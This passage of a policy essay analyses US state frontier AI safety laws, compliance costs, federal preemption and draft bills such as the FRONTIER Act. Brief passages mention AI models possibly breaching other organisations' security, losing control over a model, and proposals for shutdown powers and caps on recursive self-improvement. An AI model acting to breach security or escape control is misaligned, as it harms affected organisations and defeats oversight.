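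The main objection is that the laws bind companies that were already doing most of what the laws require. The law firm Akerman says SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies, all of which it presumes already have comprehensive safety policies. Twenty leading AI companies had signed voluntary commitments, first announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. CSIS finds that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. On this view, much of what the laws require came from the companies' existing practice.

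That is largely right about the content of the frameworks, but it leaves out what happens when a company wants to drop a promise. A company can quietly drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53, the company has to publish and explain the change, or risk a penalty for breaking the old version. OpenAI had to defend its reading of one sentence in the Preparedness Framework partly because it had legal force.

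Illinois's audits also go beyond what companies had agreed to do. On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked Illinois lawmakers to reject the bill. Companies would have had little reason to fight the audit requirement if they already met it. New York and California had both considered outside audits and dropped them.

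The audits will still be only as useful as the commitments they check. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical one, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can't break because it doesn't require the company to do anything.

The three laws therefore amount to a national standard requiring about a dozen companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. They don't set a standard for how safe a model must be, and they do little about the strongest open-weight models, which probably fall below the computing threshold.

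### What compliance costs

No developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with these laws. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, but gave no figure. Most such companies are far below the $500 million revenue threshold. He argued that more of them will cross it as AI revenue grows. That is plausible, but a company with that much revenue can hire lawyers.

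A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose a company just above the threshold assigns 20 people to compliance at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for an audit:

20 × $400,000 + $2 million = $10 million

For a developer with $500 million in revenue, spending $10 million on compliance would take 2 percent of that revenue. If all its sales are American and are proportional to population, the three states bring in about $105 million, so leaving them would cost far more in sales than it saved. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same $10 million would be 0.05 percent. The added cost is probably lower for companies that already employ people to do this work. It could be higher if the rules delayed a release, though none of the three laws requires a delay.

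The result is different for a developer that gives away its weights and sells nothing in those states. It would lose $10 million without protecting any sales, so it would have good reason to stay outside their jurisdiction.

### Pressure for stronger rules

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the original law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In October, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*.

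Such requests fit Vogel's point about producers that can comply more cheaply than their rivals, not the prediction that developers will flee regulation. But the companies may also be worried about what their models can do.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that he presented the plan as an example for the country. The plan would test the California effect much harder than SB 53 has, because a cap on self-improvement would restrict research inside laboratories, and a company can move its research more easily than its customers. If the cap covered only research done in California, a developer could escape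 it by moving that research to Texas and still sell the resulting models to Californians.

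## How federal law can override or strengthen state rules

Congress could make rules like the states' much harder to avoid by enacting them as federal law, because a developer can't escape a federal rule by moving to another state. It could also override the states' rules. By early December 2026 it had done neither, and the president and a federal agency had made the main attempts to override state AI laws.

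### Three kinds of preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law.

Express preemption occurs when Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from making certain rules. Such statutes often include savings clauses, which list the powers states keep, and courts have to decide which state rules are barred and which are saved.

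Even without such wording, conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. An injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag, but the Supreme Court held that her claim would remove a choice the rules had deliberately left open. If a federal law deliberately let developers publish weights after certain tests, a state ban on publishing them could fail for the same reason. Courts also sometimes infer that Congress meant federal law alone to govern a whole field.

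Foreign-affairs preemption protects the national government's dealings with other countries. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany on a different way to settle those claims, and the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, but it doesn't single out any country. A state law aimed at Chinese models would be more vulnerable, especially if the president reached an agreement with China on the same subject.

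An executive order tells federal officials what to do, and it can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his instruction did not bind Texas. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them.

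Under Canada's equivalent doctrine, paramountcy, a federal law overrides a provincial one if nobody could obey both, or if the provincial law frustrates the federal law's purpose. Parliament's first broad AI bill died in January 2025, so it never overrode any provincial law.

### From the moratorium to the FTC

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have blocked AI-specific rules on development, deployment and use, but not laws that treated AI like any other technology. The Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption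 that November. That attempt also failed.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order's other main threat was to withhold certain federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

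The task force can sue, but a judge still has to find that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Its best-known case, against Colorado's first AI act, produced no ruling on that act because the state replaced it. The funding threat also has a legal weakness. Congress may attach conditions to federal money if they are clear and related to the programme's purpose, but officials can't invent new ones on their own. A state that needs the money might still soften a bill to avoid a fight.

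The order does not appear to have stopped the states in general. Six months later, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law the following month.

In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House wanted Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new regulator. The framework only made recommendations, so it did not change any state rule. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal requirements.

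The 2025 executive order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers would force a company to deceive its customers. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The proposal claims conflict preemption, describing a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

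The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Precedent partly supports EPIC. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits over inadequate drug warnings, and the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight. A policy statement is also weaker than a regulation. Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would mainly threaten state rules about a model's answers, since a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't require a model to give false answers.

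### The June draft

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* argues that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days earlier. Khan (2026) notes that the blueprint would also have written recent and pending state laws into federal law.

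For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would not have preempted laws on use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office listed California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of the state's AI-marking law among those that would be preempted. It described the three frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version.

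State laws on companion chatbots would have survived federal preemption, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. But development is hard to separate from deployment for open weights. Publishing the weights is the developer's final step and also what lets others start using the model, so a state ban on publishing could count as a rule about either development or deployment.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn existing state protections into a national maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft bill the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make the whole bill harmful as written.

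### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers assess and manage catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to government about serious incidents.

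The savings clauses protect rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, rules for a state government's own purchases and use of AI, and general laws that don't target AI developers. The rules for deployers and users may not impose duties on developers about training, testing or release.

The word "new" could mean that states may keep their existing laws, but the bill also says that no state may "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A court would probably find their main duties preempted. AB 2013 would be more likely to survive than under the June draft, because the data summaries it requires mostly have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. California's rule for websites that host models should survive the bill because it doesn't regulate developers, but Section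 230 would still threaten it.

The bill's effect is less clear for a state law that bans the release of dangerous models but doesn't require disclosure, audits or reports. Such a ban falls outside the three barred areas, but the savings clauses don't protect it. A developer could argue that it conflicts with the bill's own system for stopping dangerous models. Governor Newsom's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would raise the same question, but the bill would clearly bar his plan for mandatory outside oversight.

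The federal duties would be stronger than the states' in several ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to include. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. Illinois's auditors only have to check whether a company followed the law and its own plan. Developers would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

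Penalties would also grow with time. The maximum is $1 million for each violation for each day, so for one violation lasting a month:

30 days × $1 million = $30 million

State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for these penalties. Ohio can't enforce California's law, but it could seek these penalties.

Other companies would face fewer duties. The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Take a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI:

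3 × $300 million = $900 million

This developer is large under the state laws but not under the FRONTIER Act. It would no longer need a safety framework, but it would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A start-up with little revenue and a very large training budget could be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws.

The bar on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would then have up to a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. Unless Congress changed this, the states' framework rules could lapse months before the federal ones began.

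The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with possible renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. This would limit improvised actions like the 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026, if officials cited that kind of risk to justify them.

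### A federal floor and a Senate draft

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the preemption to a floor. State laws that protect people better than the federal one would remain in force, and weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast. Much would depend on who decides which law protects people better. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. But a state rule requiring developers to publish more details of dangerous test results might inform the public better and also help an attacker.

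Senators were working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but no text was public by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

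| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | State rules on development | State rules on deployment and use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Failed | Mostly blocked for ten years | AI-specific rules mostly blocked, general laws survive |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force for federal officials | Survive unless a court strikes them down | Same |
| White House framework | Recommendation | Survive unless Congress acts | Same |
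| FTC statement | Proposed in July | Disclosure rules mostly unaffected | Rules about a model's answers open to challenge |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, followed by a narrower bill | Blocked for three years | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Blocked on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Survive if they put no duties on developers' training, testing or release |
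| Trahan's federal floor | Proposed revision | Survive if more protective | Probably survive |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation when last reported | Probably blocked, but scope unknown | Unknown |

None of these bills is likely to pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats will then control both chambers. That improves the prospects for a federal floor, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and the president could veto a law that left stricter state rules in place. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that preemption would need support from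 both parties.

### What national power adds

The federal government has some powers that states lack, including control over exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also applied to some weights made abroad with American chips, but it exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

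Although the exemption was practical, it oddly meant that a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India but not to publish them worldwide.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The remaining export controls mainly concern hardware. Companies need licences to send many advanced AI chips to China, and other rules restrict knowingly helping certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programmes. Published software and technology generally fall outside the export regulations.

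Chip controls are the only American measure that can affect a Chinese open-weight model before it exists. They make large training runs slower and more expensive, but they evidently haven't prevented them.

The federal government can also block foreign products from the American market. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, though customers could legally keep the copies they had. The ban was effective partly because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas downloaded model weights keep working without them.

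Sanctions might be harder to use. The main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A company that published weights could argue that they are informational materials too.

TikTok also allows a direct comparison of state and national power. Montana banned the app in 2023, but a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment, interfered with foreign affairs and burdened commerce. Congress then passed a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025, but the Trump administration repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

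States cannot make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for some agreements with foreign governments, but they can still cooperate with those governments informally. In 2020 a federal judge rejected the federal government's claim that California had broken these rules by linking its carbon market with Quebec's. California and Quebec could probably coordinate their AI audits in a similar way. But neither could offer China easier access to American chips in return for a promise not to publish certain model weights.

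### Would a national law stop foreign open weights?

The FRONTIER Act would do little about models like Kimi K3. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states, and K3 probably falls below that. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill's bar on state rules, however, protects developers of any AI model, including those below the threshold. California therefore could not require risk disclosures from developers of models like K3, even though the bill would not require them either.

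Emergency orders would have similar limits. An order could cover modified versions of a frontier model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A hosting company that had independently downloaded the weights could apparently keep running them.

Congress could pass a tougher law forbidding American websites and hosts from offering a particular foreign model. It could make an exception to Section 230, and the Dormant Commerce Clause would not prevent it from acting. An American host couldn't avoid the rule by moving to another state. Most businesses would probably stop using the model, and it would become harder to find.

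Such a law would still face a First Amendment challenge, and the TikTok ruling might not be enough to uphold it. The Court relied heavily on the danger that China would collect data from 170 million American users, but a model running on a private computer in Ohio doesn't have to send data to China.

| Target | State power | Federal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American developer | Depends on its connection to the state | Applies wherever it is in the country |
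| Chinese developer with American customers | Can sue over local sales, but may not collect | Can also restrict its chips or ban its service nationwide |
| American download site or host | Section 230 and the Commerce Clause are obstacles | Congress can remove both obstacles, but not the First Amendment |
| Copies on foreign websites | Almost none | Pressure on other governments |
| Copies on private computers | Can punish harmful use that it discovers | Same, with investigators across the country |

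A determined attacker could get around a national ban in the same ways as a state ban, so it is unfair to call state laws useless just because Chinese weights remain available. The national government's advantages are that it can regulate every American host at once, slow foreign training, and negotiate with the governments that control foreign developers.

### Acting now or waiting for Congress

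The simplest argument for state action is that Congress has had several chances to legislate and has passed nothing. Without SB 53, California's developers would have no legal duty to follow their own safety plans. State laws also give Congress tested rules to copy. The FRONTIER Act's definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk closely follow SB 53's wording, and CSIS regards the state experiments as a possible blueprint for a federal law. Preempting state laws before anyone has agreed on a replacement would remove the protection they provide.

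Supporters of a single national rule say it would be clearer and less costly than a patchwork of state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A national regulator could also use classified information about weapons, which a state agency would struggle to obtain.

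The complaint about cost is weak for the three frontier laws, because a large company can satisfy all of them with nearly the same documents. Chatbot rules differ much more, so the complaint is stronger there, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

As a compromise, ARI would accept narrow preemption on certain conditions. It wants government to check the safety of frontier models until a reliable market in private auditors develops. That would at least give people something in exchange for the state laws they would lose.

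The case for a single national rule is strongest for the release of open weights. If Congress set a minimum standard, a state could require stricter safeguards for a hosted chatbot without changing the service elsewhere. But a state's stricter rule on publishing weights would affect the whole country, because a developer can't keep a published file out of one state. Congress could reasonably set the rule on releasing weights itself and leave states free to go further on audits, hosted services and use.
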